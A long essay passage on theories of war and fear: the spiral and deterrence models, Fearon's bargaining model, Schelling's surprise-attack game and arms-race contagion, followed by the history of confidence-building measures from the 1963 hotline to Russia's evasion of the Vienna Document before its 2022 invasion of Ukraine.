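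He found ordinary security dilemmas inside the larger conflict. After the mid-1960s, each side built weapons because it feared falling behind, not because it sought nuclear superiority to coerce the other. The Soviet army kept a large force in Europe positioned for attack. The archives have revealed no serious plan for an unprovoked invasion of Western Europe, but Western leaders had to assume the worst, and the United States added nuclear options that threatened the Soviet Union in turn. A defensive posture would have served Moscow better, as Gorbachev eventually saw.

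Fear of war also made leaders more cautious, which the spiral model does not predict. According to Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington, Stalin believed by the early 1950s that the United States was preparing an all-out war of aggression. Jervis notes that this belief made Soviet policy more cautious. In the Cuban missile crisis, too, each leader settled for less than he could probably have got, because failing to agree was too dangerous. Nuclear weapons may account for much of this caution, so governments without them might not show it.

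Jervis concluded that the root of the Cold War was "a clash of social systems". That counts against the spiral model as an account of the whole rivalry, though he thought the model still described the arms race. He remained unsure about the general question, and later wrote that he had given different answers about the Cold War over the years.

### Opposite advice from the same evidence

If Surland moved its guns to the river bank out of fear, Norland should offer reassurance, because adding guns of its own will frighten Surland further. If Surland plans to invade, Norland should add guns, because a concession will encourage Surland. Both explanations fit the evidence equally well, so Norland's cabinet can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do.

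In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) describes the same choice for American policy towards China and Russia. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state with more military strength and clear resolve, but an insecure state is a harder problem. Jervis saw the same difficulty with Iran and North Korea. If they wanted nuclear weapons mainly for protection against the United States, sanctions and threats would probably make them want the weapons more.

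Advocates of deterrence often argue that a government unsure of a rival's aims should choose firmness, because conciliating an aggressor is the worse mistake. In an example with made-up numbers, the chance of war, in percent, depends on Norland's policy and Surland's real aims.

| Norland's policy | Surland wants conquest | Surland wants only safety |
|---|---|---|
| More bridges and guns | 20 | 15 |
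| Scrap the bridges and negotiate | 50 | 5 |
| Build forts and negotiate | 25 | 7 |

If forts are impossible, Norland should buy more bridges and guns whenever it thinks the chance that Surland wants conquest is above 25 percent. Even at 30 percent, when Surland is more than twice as likely to be frightened as greedy, firmness is safer. This threshold depends on the table's assumption that conciliating an aggressor raises the risk of war to 50 percent. If it raised the risk only to 30 percent, Norland would have to be at least 50 percent sure of Surland's hostility before firmness was the safer choice.

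The third row matches a suggestion in Jervis's 1976 book that a government unsure of its adversary should look for policies that do tolerably well whichever model is true. With these numbers, forts and talks are the best choice when the chance that Surland wants conquest is between about 8 and 61 percent, but never when the cabinet is certain of Surland's aims. Jervis says such a policy includes an unmistakably defensive posture, safeguards against being exploited, and a readiness to answer both friendship and hostility. The approach works only where forts, or something like them, are available.

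He also advised people arguing over policy to ask themselves what behaviour by the adversary would bear on their view, in a passage quoted by the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a collection of study notes. A minister who reads a Surland withdrawal as a trick and a Surland advance as proof of hostility could not name any behaviour that would change their mind.

According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, standing firm is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because it will read any concession as weakness. But some aggressors sincerely think they are the injured party, and standing firm against them is more dangerous. The handout also lists concessions as riskier when the other state is strong, when its claims are illegitimate, or when the concession would help it take more.

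### Taiwan and the year 2027

American forecasts of a Chinese attack on Taiwan show all these difficulties. Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, told a Senate committee in March 2021 that the threat to Taiwan would be manifest "in the next six years". Officials and journalists soon turned this into a date, 2027. In January 2023 an American air force general, Mike Minihan, wrote to his officers that he had a gut feeling they would be fighting China in 2025, but no such war occurred that year.

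Burns, the CIA director, was more careful. In February 2023 he said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, had ordered his army to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to invade in that year or any other. The Pentagon also described a capability in its annual report on the Chinese military, published in December 2025, judging that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The American intelligence agencies addressed intentions in their annual threat assessment of March 2026, judging that China's leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

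Evidence that Xi has no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 would not much reassure someone who holds the deterrence model. China claims the island, has never renounced the use of force, and is building the ships and missiles that an invasion would need. Zeira had reasons for thinking war unlikely, and European officials in early 2022 doubted that Russia would attack because it had so much to lose, but war came both times. If Xi has no plan to invade in 2027, the reason may be that he expects Taiwan and the United States to resist, and relaxing their defenses would remove that reason.

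A believer in the spiral model would say that American commentators turned a readiness target into a forecast of war, and that governments then acted on it. The US Navy's 2024 plan aimed to be ready by 2027 for a possible war with China. Beijing can read such preparations, along with American arms sales to Taiwan, as a decision to separate the island from China permanently. According to an American official, Xi told Biden in November 2023 that he had heard the reports of Chinese plans for 2027 or 2035 and that there were no such plans, but he would probably have denied them even if they existed.

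The conditions in the MIT handout do not settle the matter either. China is strong, and holding Taiwan would improve its military position in the Pacific, which is a reason for firmness. But its leaders regard their claim as legitimate, which makes firmness more dangerous. The usual compromise is also harder to find here. Mines and anti-ship missiles on Taiwan are much like Norland's forts, since nobody could invade China with them. But Beijing fears Taiwan's permanent independence rather than an invasion, and weapons that make Taiwan safer can add to that fear. Advocates of a middle course therefore want Washington to pair the weapons with assurances that it does not support independence, though critics disagree with them about whether Beijing would believe those assurances.

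## The view that expectations start wars only when striking first pays

The spiral model and the deterrence model both explain how governments come to threaten each other, but not why they then fight instead of settling. The American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), called this the central puzzle about war. Whatever border a war produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it without fighting. This holds even for a government that expects to gain from the war, because a treaty would give it the same land without the losses of war. Fearon concluded that an explanation of war between rational governments has to show what stopped them from reaching or keeping such an agreement.

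Suppose Norland and Surland both claim a valley worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole valley, and each suffers losses worth 0.15. Norland can expect 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35 from a war, so it prefers any treaty that gives it more than that. Surland can expect the same, so it prefers any treaty that leaves Norland with less than 0.65. Both would therefore rather accept any border that gives Norland between 0.35 and 0.65 of the valley than fight.

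Slantchev (2014), in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, also concludes from this model that a government that is sure to lose can still bargain, because it can inflict losses on the winner. At most one of the two governments can prefer war to the existing border, so the other can always concede enough to satisfy it and still do better than by fighting.

### When the attacker has better odds

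Fearon illustrates his exception with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Both would gain from leaving each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to do so. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

Armies are in the same position if an attacker is more likely to win than a defender. Let *f* be Norland's chance of winning if it strikes first, and *s* its chance if Surland does. Let *x* be Norland's share of the valley under a treaty, and let *n* and *u* be the costs of war to Norland and Surland. Norland keeps the treaty if *x* is more than f − n. Surland, which would win with a chance of 1 − s by striking first, keeps it if *x* is less than s + u. A border that satisfies both governments exists only if

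f − s < n + u

The first-strike advantage must be smaller than the two sides' combined costs of war. In the table, each side's cost is still 0.15, so the combined cost is 0.30.

| Norland's chance of winning if it strikes first | If Surland strikes first | First-strike advantage | Borders that both would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | None |

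In the bottom row, Norland would attack unless it had more than 0.55 of the valley, and Surland would attack if Norland had more than 0.45. If the border runs down the middle, both governments want to attack, which could not happen without a first-strike advantage. Both would still prefer a treaty that a third party enforced, since they cannot both strike first.

Fearon doubts that many wars begin this way. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them reasoning that one side would always want to attack. This does not surprise him, since they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then.

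He thought first-strike advantages do more harm by leaving less room for a settlement. Suppose the existing border gives Norland 0.54 of the valley, and Surland's cost of war then falls from 0.15 to 0.10 without Norland noticing. With no first-strike advantage, Surland would still accept any border that gives Norland less than 0.60. With the odds in the middle row, it would accept no more than 0.50, so it would attack. Norland could prevent the war by giving up a little land, but it doesn't know it needs to. Surland could tell Norland that its costs had fallen, but it would say the same if they hadn't, because the claim might win it land.

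Fearon found that other kinds of offensive advantage have different effects. If attacking merely takes fewer resources than defending, the range of borders both sides would accept shrinks, but this kind of war trap does not arise. If modern weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, governments that care mostly about survival may become less willing to fight. So the claim that offensive advantage causes war, which is central to Jervis's account of the spiral, holds for only some kinds of advantage.

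### Expecting to be weak

Fearon traces preventive war to a similar inability to make binding promises. Suppose the valley yields 1 a year for ten years and a war costs each side 1. Norland has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but only a 0.3 chance from next year on. War now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to Norland.

If Norland waits, Surland can offer it at most this year's whole yield, 1. Next year Surland only has to leave Norland what a war would bring it by then, 0.3 × 9 − 1 = 1.7. Waiting is therefore worth at most 2.7, so Norland attacks. Both would do better if Surland could commit to giving Norland 0.65 of the yield every year. Norland would get 6.5, and Surland would get 3.5 instead of the 2 it can expect from a war. But nobody can hold Surland to that promise once it is strong.

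In this example Norland only has to expect that it will be weak and that Surland will take advantage. It need not expect Surland ever to attack. Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism operates in preventive and preemptive war, since both involve a large and rapid shift in power. In the preemptive case, a first strike can shift power within a day. Fearon thought that preventive motives had mattered more often than preemptive ones.

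### The burglar and the householder

In the bottom row of the first table, Norland attacks even if it is certain that Surland will not, so expecting an attack adds nothing to its motive. Expectations matter in milder cases, where each side would rather live in peace than attack, but would rather attack than be attacked first.

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such cases in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagines a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot first because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, or because he thinks the householder expects him to. Schelling calls the corresponding danger between states the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack".

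Some invented payoffs show how strong the fear has to be. The numbers are Norland's, and Surland's are the mirror image.

| | Surland waits | Surland strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Norland waits** | 0 | −10 |
| **Norland strikes** | −4 | −7 |

Let *q* be Norland's estimate of the chance that Surland will strike. If Norland waits, it can expect −10q. If it strikes, it can expect −4(1 − q) − 7q, or −4 − 3q. Striking is better when 7q is greater than 4, so Norland strikes once it thinks the chance of a Surland attack is above 4 in 7, or about 57 percent. Schelling gives a general version of this test, which compares the loss from attacking by mistake with the loss from mistakenly failing to attack. Here the first is 4, the loss from striking a neighbour who would have waited, and the second is 3, the extra loss from waiting for one who strikes.

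If both governments are sure the other will wait, each gets 0 by waiting and −4 by striking, so both wait. If both are sure the other will strike, each gets −7 by striking and −10 by waiting, so both strike. In each case, both governments' expectations prove correct. Game theorists call each outcome an equilibrium because neither government can do better by changing its own choice alone. The weapons, aims and costs are the same in both, and a forecast of either outcome would come true if both governments believed it.

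The threshold depends on what a surprise attack can achieve. If more of Norland's forces would survive one, so that it would lose 8 instead of 10 by waiting, Norland would strike only if it thought an attack more than 80 percent likely.

### Does fear multiply?

Schelling wanted to know whether fear can turn a small danger into a larger one between two rational opponents, as each thinks about what the other is thinking. He first tried multiplying an endless series of probabilities: that the burglar wants to shoot, that he thinks the householder wants to, that he thinks the householder thinks he wants to, and so on. He gave this up because he had no rule for working out the later terms, so each would have to be a separate guess.

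He then supposed that each side has some known chance of attacking by accident or irrationally. He expected the two risks to compound, but they did not. With the payoffs in the table, if each government has a 20 percent chance of attacking for no good reason, that is below the 57 percent threshold and each decides to wait. Each can work out that the other has also decided to wait, so the danger from either side stays at 20 percent. If the chance is 60 percent, both decide to strike immediately. The extra layers of suspicion make no difference in Schelling's model, and the risk either stays where it started or jumps to certainty. Fearon cites a 1989 article in which Powell also denies that the risks compound between rational adversaries.

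Schelling did find ways to bring the multiplier back. If the two men in the hall are nervous, each sees the other's hand shake and becomes more likely to shoot, and Schelling's equations for this produce the mutual aggravation he was looking for. A cabinet can behave in much the same way even if every minister is calm, because when ministers have different thresholds for attacking and attendance varies, a vote to attack becomes gradually more likely as the danger grows.

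A faulty warning system has a similar effect, which he considered important in real military decisions. Suppose Norland's alarm sounds on 90 percent of nights when an attack is coming and, by error, on 1 percent of quiet nights. If Norland put the chance of attack that night at 1 percent before the alarm, the alarm raises its estimate to about 48 percent, and it waits. If it started at 2 percent, the alarm raises the estimate to about 65 percent, and it strikes. Surland now has to fear Norland's false alarms as well as Norland's plans. The false alarms add about one percentage point to the nightly risk, which can raise Surland's estimate from 1 percent to 2 and lead it to strike when its own alarm sounds.

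### How a few determined governments can unravel peace

Schelling's all-or-nothing result requires each side to know how dangerous the other is. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, drops that assumption. In its model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Each knows what it would give up to arm, in money or other aims, but not what its neighbour would give up. Nearly all governments would like it best if neither armed, but would rather arm if the neighbour does. A few would arm whatever the neighbour did.

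Suppose a government loses 12 if its neighbour gets new weapons and it doesn't, and gains 0.5 if it alone gets them. Each government's cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A government with a cost below 0.5 always arms, so there is at least a 5 percent chance that a neighbour will arm. A government with a cost of 1 would prefer that neither side armed. But protection against that 5 percent chance is worth 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 to it, and the 95 percent chance of an advantage over an unarmed neighbour is worth another 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The total, 1.075, is more than its cost, so it arms too.

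By the same calculation, every government with a cost below 1.075 arms, which raises the share that arms to about 11 percent. This gives governments with slightly higher costs a reason to arm, and the share rises to 17 percent, then 25, 34, 44, 55, 69 and 84. At the tenth step every government arms. One careful minister can reason through all these steps before anybody has built anything. The only equilibrium is an arms race, although 19 governments in 20 would have been happiest without one.

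This strengthens the reply to Schweller that a few predators are enough to make peaceful states fear one another. Baliga and Sjöström's later survey, *Causes of War* (2024), quotes Hobbes's similar argument that "though the wicked were fewer than the righteous", people must suspect everyone because they cannot tell the two apart.

If no government had a cost between 0.5 and 2, the chain would stop at the second step, because arming is not yet worth more than 1.075. Only the determined 5 percent would arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain if, for every level of cost, the share of governments below that level, multiplied by the loss from falling behind, is at least as large as the cost. Kydd's more hopeful conclusion about peaceful states came from a model with only a few distinct types of government, which leaves gaps of this kind. The dispute between the two models is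 therefore partly about how many governments lie between peaceful and determined, which nobody has measured. Baliga and Sjöström's contagion also needs doubt on both sides, so it could not take hold if everyone knew one government's costs.

### How talk can restore peace

Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talking works, even though every government wants its neighbour to stay unarmed and will say whatever achieves that. It depends on the governments in the middle, whose costs of arming are fairly low but who are willing to stay unarmed if they can be sure their neighbour will too. They care most about matching what the neighbour does.

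Before deciding, each government announces that it is a dove or a hawk. Governments with high costs sincerely say dove. The determined arms builders also say dove, hoping to find their neighbour unarmed. The governments in the middle say hawk. If two hawks meet, neither arms, since each has learned that the other is not a determined arms builder. If a hawk meets a dove, both arm. If two doves meet, the sincere ones stay unarmed, at a small risk that their neighbour is a determined arms builder.

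The middle governments enter some additional arms races by saying hawk, but they are never taken by surprise. They also leave the group that says dove, which opens a gap in the chain. When governments determined to arm are rare enough, talk cuts the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero.

Baliga and Sjöström match these roles to historical leaders. Hitler played the insincere dove in 1935, when he signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one. Ronald Reagan played the hawk, calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire" before he concluded arms control agreements with it. The examples illustrate the strategies but do not test the theory, since a historian can assign a role to almost any leader once the outcome is known. The model also always has another equilibrium, in which both sides ignore everything they hear.

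Talk also cannot fix a faulty warning system, because the problem there is not ignorance of the other side's wishes. Baliga and Sjöström say that their findings about talk do not apply to decisions to start a war if leaders see a large advantage in moving first. Reassurance does not help when a government is tempted to strike a neighbour that it knows will wait.

### More weapons, safer or not

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find that the spiral model and the deterrence model can both be right about arming. In their model, a government may break the peace from a predatory motive, which is what it would gain by attacking a peaceful neighbour, or a preemptive motive, which is what it would lose by waiting for a hostile one to attack. If both sides have the same information, more weapons always help keep the peace. Under strategic risk,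 where their information differs and neither can be sure what the other will do, adding weapons can make peace harder to keep at some levels of armament and easier at others.

An invented example with payoffs adapted from the burglar problem shows how this might happen. The arsenals grow from row to row, and only the largest have many weapons that would survive a surprise attack.

| Arsenals | Strike a neighbour who waits | Both strike | Wait for a neighbour who strikes | Strike if an attack is likelier than |
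|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −4 | −7 | −10 | 57 percent |
| Medium | −5 | −9 | −16 | 42 percent |
| Large | −15 | −18 | −20 | 88 percent |

Attacking a peaceful neighbour becomes less attractive with each row, so each increase in arsenals would make governments safer if they were sure of each other's peaceful intentions. But medium arsenals also make it much worse to be attacked while waiting, which lowers the threshold for striking. A government that saw a 50% chance of attack would wait in the first and third rows and strike in the second. This fifty-fifty test is the simplest form of what game theorists call risk dominance. In their survey, Baliga and Sjöström credit Chassang and Padró i Miquel with a condition of this kind for when peace can last between governments that face each other repeatedly.

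Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal strength can help to keep the peace under strategic risk, and that the prospect of outside peacekeepers may give each side more reason for restraint. Unequal strength may help because a much stronger state has little to fear from a surprise attack, so its weaker neighbour has less reason to expect it to attack preemptively.

### What this leaves of the spiral model

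Fearon accepts that the security dilemma may well produce arms races and competition for territory, but he denies that it explains war by itself. Suppose Norland's bridges frighten Surland into attacking. If Norland foresaw this and bought them anyway, we still have to explain why the two governments could not find a bargain that both preferred to war. If Norland did not foresee it, the cause was a miscalculation, and we still have to explain why Surland could not have made its alarm clear in time.

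Fear may also make a government back down. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that aggression on one side encourages aggression on the other only when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, as in a game of chicken, each side becomes more cautious as it expects the other to be tougher. A forecast of war would then tend to make war less likely, which fits the caution that Jervis found in Soviet and American leaders during the Cold War.

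When striking first pays, this view supports the spiral model more fully than its critics usually do. Baliga and Sjöström's survey adds a stage in which governments decide whether to mobilize before they decide whether to attack. If determined attackers are rare, the most peaceful governments do not mobilize, to signal that they are peaceful. But two governments that want only security, and would lose less from fighting, will both mobilize as a precaution. Each then sees the other's mobilization and attacks, even though neither has misread anything.

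On this view, whether expectations start a war depends on what leaders believe about striking first, and those beliefs can be wrong. A general staff that overrates surprise will act on its estimate just as it would if the estimate were correct. So a spiral theorist can accept Fearon's arithmetic and still think expectations dangerous, if armies habitually overestimate the attacker's chances.

To prevent war, a spiral theorist would have Norland convince Surland of its good intentions. Schelling would also have Norland make its own surprise attack less likely to succeed. He compared the two governments to distrustful business partners with separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. In the burglar game, suppose Surland has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally. That is enough to make Norland strike first, and both sides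 get −7. If Norland gave Surland a radar good enough to rule out surprise, Norland would get −7 from striking whatever Surland did. Norland would then do better to wait, for an expected payoff of −6, and Surland, knowing this, would have no reason to strike out of fear.

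## The view that notice and inspection can correct expectations of attack

Governments seldom give a rival a radar, which Schelling's argument implies Norland should do, but they have found simpler ways to make surprise attacks harder. For example, Norland can announce its exercises six weeks ahead and let Surland's officers observe them. Diplomats call such agreed steps confidence-building measures.

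Notice and inspection work as costly signals of the kind that Glaser and Kydd described. A peaceful army that gives notice of an exercise loses some flexibility and may have to show visitors its poorly maintained vehicles. An army planning to invade loses surprise, on which its whole plan may depend.

Suppose Norland puts the chance of a Surland attack this year at 10 percent, and Surland's troops will gather near the river at some point whatever its plans are. The two governments have agreed to give 42 days' notice of such gatherings. A peaceful Surland would remember to give notice 95 percent of the time. A Surland that meant to attack would give notice 20 percent of the time, hoping to pass off its preparations as an exercise. If the notice arrives, Norland should lower its estimate from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If the troops gather without notice, Norland should raise its estimate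 to 64 percent.

In the burglar game, Norland struck first once it thought an attack more than 57 percent likely, so a jump to 64 percent caused by a letter lost in Surland's foreign ministry could start a war. The two governments therefore also need a quick way to ask for an explanation and check the answer.

A missing notice is a useful warning only if peaceful governments normally send one. If a peaceful Surland forgot or ignored the rule half the time, unannounced troops would raise Norland's estimate of the chance of attack only from 10 percent to 15 percent.

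### How the rules developed

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 without reaching a conclusion. According to the history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed that the two heads of government badly needed a fast way to reach each other. The memorandum set up the hotline in June 1963, using teleprinters rather than telephones. A telegraph line ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. Each side wrote in its own language and supplied the other with machines to print it. Kennedy (1963) called the hotline "a limited but practical step".

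The United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. Such a message proves little on its own, since a government about to attack could send it too. It helps most when the receiver can check it against something visible, such as where the ships go next.

In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships bumped one another at sea and pilots made threatening passes. The two navies agreed on rules in the Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, neither side may simulate an attack on the other's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights at their bridges. Each side gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and naval officers meet every year to review complaints. A captain under a mock attack can't be sure until the last seconds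 that it isn't real, and the rules spare him from having to judge, though they don't limit weapons. Twelve NATO members, including the United States, eventually signed such agreements with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*.

The OSCE, the European security organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, says the measures in the Helsinki Final Act were a response to the worry that a large exercise on land could turn into an invasion. Thirty-five states signed the Act in August 1975 and promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. By the following January NATO had given notice of seven exercises, including every one above the threshold, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1976). Giving notice was a small concession for NATO. Inviting observers was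 optional, and the Soviet Union had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. The rule also applied only to troops in the field, so it did not cover Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons.

Negotiators in Stockholm wrote much stricter rules between 1984 and 1986. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) gives the text and a history of the talks. For eighteen months the Soviet Union argued for general declarations and NATO for concrete rules. The deadlock broke in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept inspections on its territory. The conference was due to end on 19 September, but the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished on 22 September.

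Under the Stockholm rules, each state sends the others a calendar of its exercises every November. A state may not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless that calendar lists it, or one with more than 75,000 unless it announced the exercise two years ahead. A government that doubts a neighbour's compliance can demand an inspection. The neighbour must reply within 24 hours and let the team in within 36 hours, and a dispute about the reasons for the request may not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors can then spend 48 hours inspecting the area on foot, by car or from the air.

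The inspectors' report would reach home about four days after the request. Norland and Surland each need about ten days to call up their reservists, so a worried cabinet could inspect before it mobilized. But waiting for the report would delay mobilization by about four days, a serious loss if the troops across the river really do intend to invade.

The Stockholm rules also had gaps. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country, and it could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. If an exercise was a surprise to the troops taking part, the state had to announce it only when it began, and had to invite observers only if it lasted more than 72 hours. Armies hold such drills to find out whether they could fight at short notice, so they are the ones an observer would most want to see.

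The Vienna Document, which the same group of states adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, lowered the thresholds and added a yearly exchange of information about forces and equipment.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice required for exercises of | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
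| Observers | Optional | Required from 17,000 troops | Required from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country | Up to three a year, plus visits to check the yearly data |

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's whole territory at short notice. The host's officers flew on board, and any member could obtain the photographs.

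Separate agreements cover nuclear forces. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and then Russia, have had to notify each other at least 24 hours before every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine, stating the planned date, launch area and impact area, according to the Reagan Library (1988). The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) added 14 days' notice of one large heavy-bomber exercise each year.

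Notice of a launch helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar. In January 1995 scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message did not reach the radar crews, who saw something that looked like a missile fired from a submarine. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

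### Did the measures change what governments believed?

The first inspection under the Stockholm rules took place in August 1987, when American officers visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk and found that it matched the notice Moscow had given. Soviet officers were soon inspecting exercises in NATO countries. Only a few years earlier Moscow had treated such visits as legalized spying, so its consent also signaled a change in Soviet policy.

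Western fear of a Soviet attack faded quickly between 1987 and 1990, but nobody can say how much the inspections contributed, because Gorbachev was also withdrawing tank divisions from Eastern Europe.

The naval agreement left a clearer record. John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy under Reagan, told reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, American officers raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped." The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after Soviet officers complained. Two years later he said incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman favoured an aggressive naval strategy against the Soviet Union and had little reason to flatter its navy, so his praise carries some weight. However, his account comes from only one side and describes how the two navies behaved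 rather than what their governments expected.

Sceptics object that adversaries accept such measures only when relations have already improved, so the agreements reflect better relations rather than produce them. The Stockholm talks fit this objection well, because they gained momentum only after Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva in 1985.

The meetings between the American and Soviet navies fit it badly. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules several times while shadowing an American vessel, the *Harlan County*, in the Barents Sea. American admirals considered postponing that year's review of the Incidents at Sea Agreement, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place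 to complain about violations, and that a postponement might let Moscow claim that the Americans had breached the agreement. Two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow. It declined the usual lavish hospitality outside the capital, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks were cordial in 1981, 1982 and 1983, which were among the worst years of the Cold War.

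This suggests limiting the objection to inspections of armies on land. Neither navy wanted a collision, so both gained from the rules even while they were preparing to fight each other. Inspections of an army, however, show a rival how ready the army is and where it is weak, so a government that is thinking of using that army will want them to stop.

Monitors sometimes have nothing new to report. *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007), by the political scientist Dan Lindley, examines cases from the meetings of the great powers after Napoleon's defeat to United Nations peacekeeping. Lindley found it surprisingly hard for UN monitors in buffer zones to make two armies more transparent to each other. UN missions that were helping to rebuild a country did better, because they could refute harmful rumours among its people. If he is right, notice and inspection should matter most to those who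 cannot gather the information themselves. That was part of the case for the Open Skies Treaty. The United States had satellites that captured more than the treaty's cameras, but most members had none. By 2019 the members had flown more than 1,500 missions under the treaty.

### From Crimea to the invasion of Ukraine

Russia used the gaps in the rules repeatedly in the decade before 2022. On 26 February 2014 President Putin ordered a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops. Because the troops had no advance warning, the Vienna Document did not require Russia to give 42 days' notice. Its soldiers were seizing Crimea at the time. The next week Ukraine invited foreign inspectors under the same document, but armed men turned them back at the entrance to the peninsula.

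Russia also kept its declared numbers low. In 2017 it and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers under the full Vienna rules. Germany's defence minister thought more than 100,000 were involved. Western governments suspected that Russia was splitting one large exercise into several smaller ones under separate commands, each too small to count. This was hard to prove because the rules apply to a single activity under a single command, and the organiser decides how to describe its own activity.

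The Open Skies Treaty broke down next. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and left the treaty in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021, about two months before it invaded Ukraine. Although Russia's exit looks like a warning in hindsight, an analyst at the time could have learned little from it, because the American exit had given Moscow a reason to leave whether or not it was planning a war.

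In April 2021, when Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document's procedure for questioning unusual military activity. Russia stayed away from the meeting that followed, then announced that its exercises were over and sent some of the troops home. On 11 February 2022 Ukraine invoked it again. Russia had 48 hours to explain the forces on the border, but it did not answer and again missed the meeting. Moscow held that movements on its own territory were its own business. Russian troops were also in Belarus for an exercise that the two governments said was too small to need notice. NATO expected about 30,000 of them. On 20 February Belarus announced that they would stay, and four days later some of them drove towards Kyiv.

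Advocates of the measures can say that the rules served one of their purposes, since a government with nothing to hide would have answered. But Russia had broken or sidestepped the rules so often since 2014 that its silence was much weaker evidence than silence from a state that usually complied. Russia was like a Surland that ignores the notice rule half the time. Also, no attack had followed Ukraine's first request, so that request looked like a false alarm.

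Ukraine expected war and was right, so no inspection could have corrected its expectation. Believers in the deterrence model have this case in mind when they doubt the value of confidence-building measures. These measures remedy mistaken fear, and a government that relies on them against a determined attacker may lose time. Ukraine did not rely on them. It doubted that Russia would reply, and made its request partly to put the refusal on record.

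### What is left of the measures

The measures that expose an army's preparations have mostly collapsed between Russia and the West. In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in the Vienna Document's yearly exchange of information, and the Open Skies Treaty no longer covers Russia, whose forces most worry the other members.

The rules meant to prevent accidents have lasted better. According to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), the United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches, although the outlook for arms control between them is poor. Russia has a similar agreement with China, and India has one with Pakistan. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) notes that neither the Vienna Document nor Open Skies contained rules like those in the naval agreements, so the naval rules did not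 depend on either. Winkler thought in 2022 that the war in Ukraine could have justified withdrawing from the naval agreements too, but that they existed for just such times.

Governments now find it harder to reassure their neighbours, even when they want to. Belarus said in 2025 that it would shrink that year's Zapad exercise and move most of it away from its western border. It also invited foreign observers, and American officers attended. But Russian drones had entered Polish airspace just before the exercise began, and Poland closed its border with Belarus for nearly two weeks. After the exercise of February 2022, Polish ministers had good reason to doubt that a smaller one was harmless.

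### Military AI and the US-China channel

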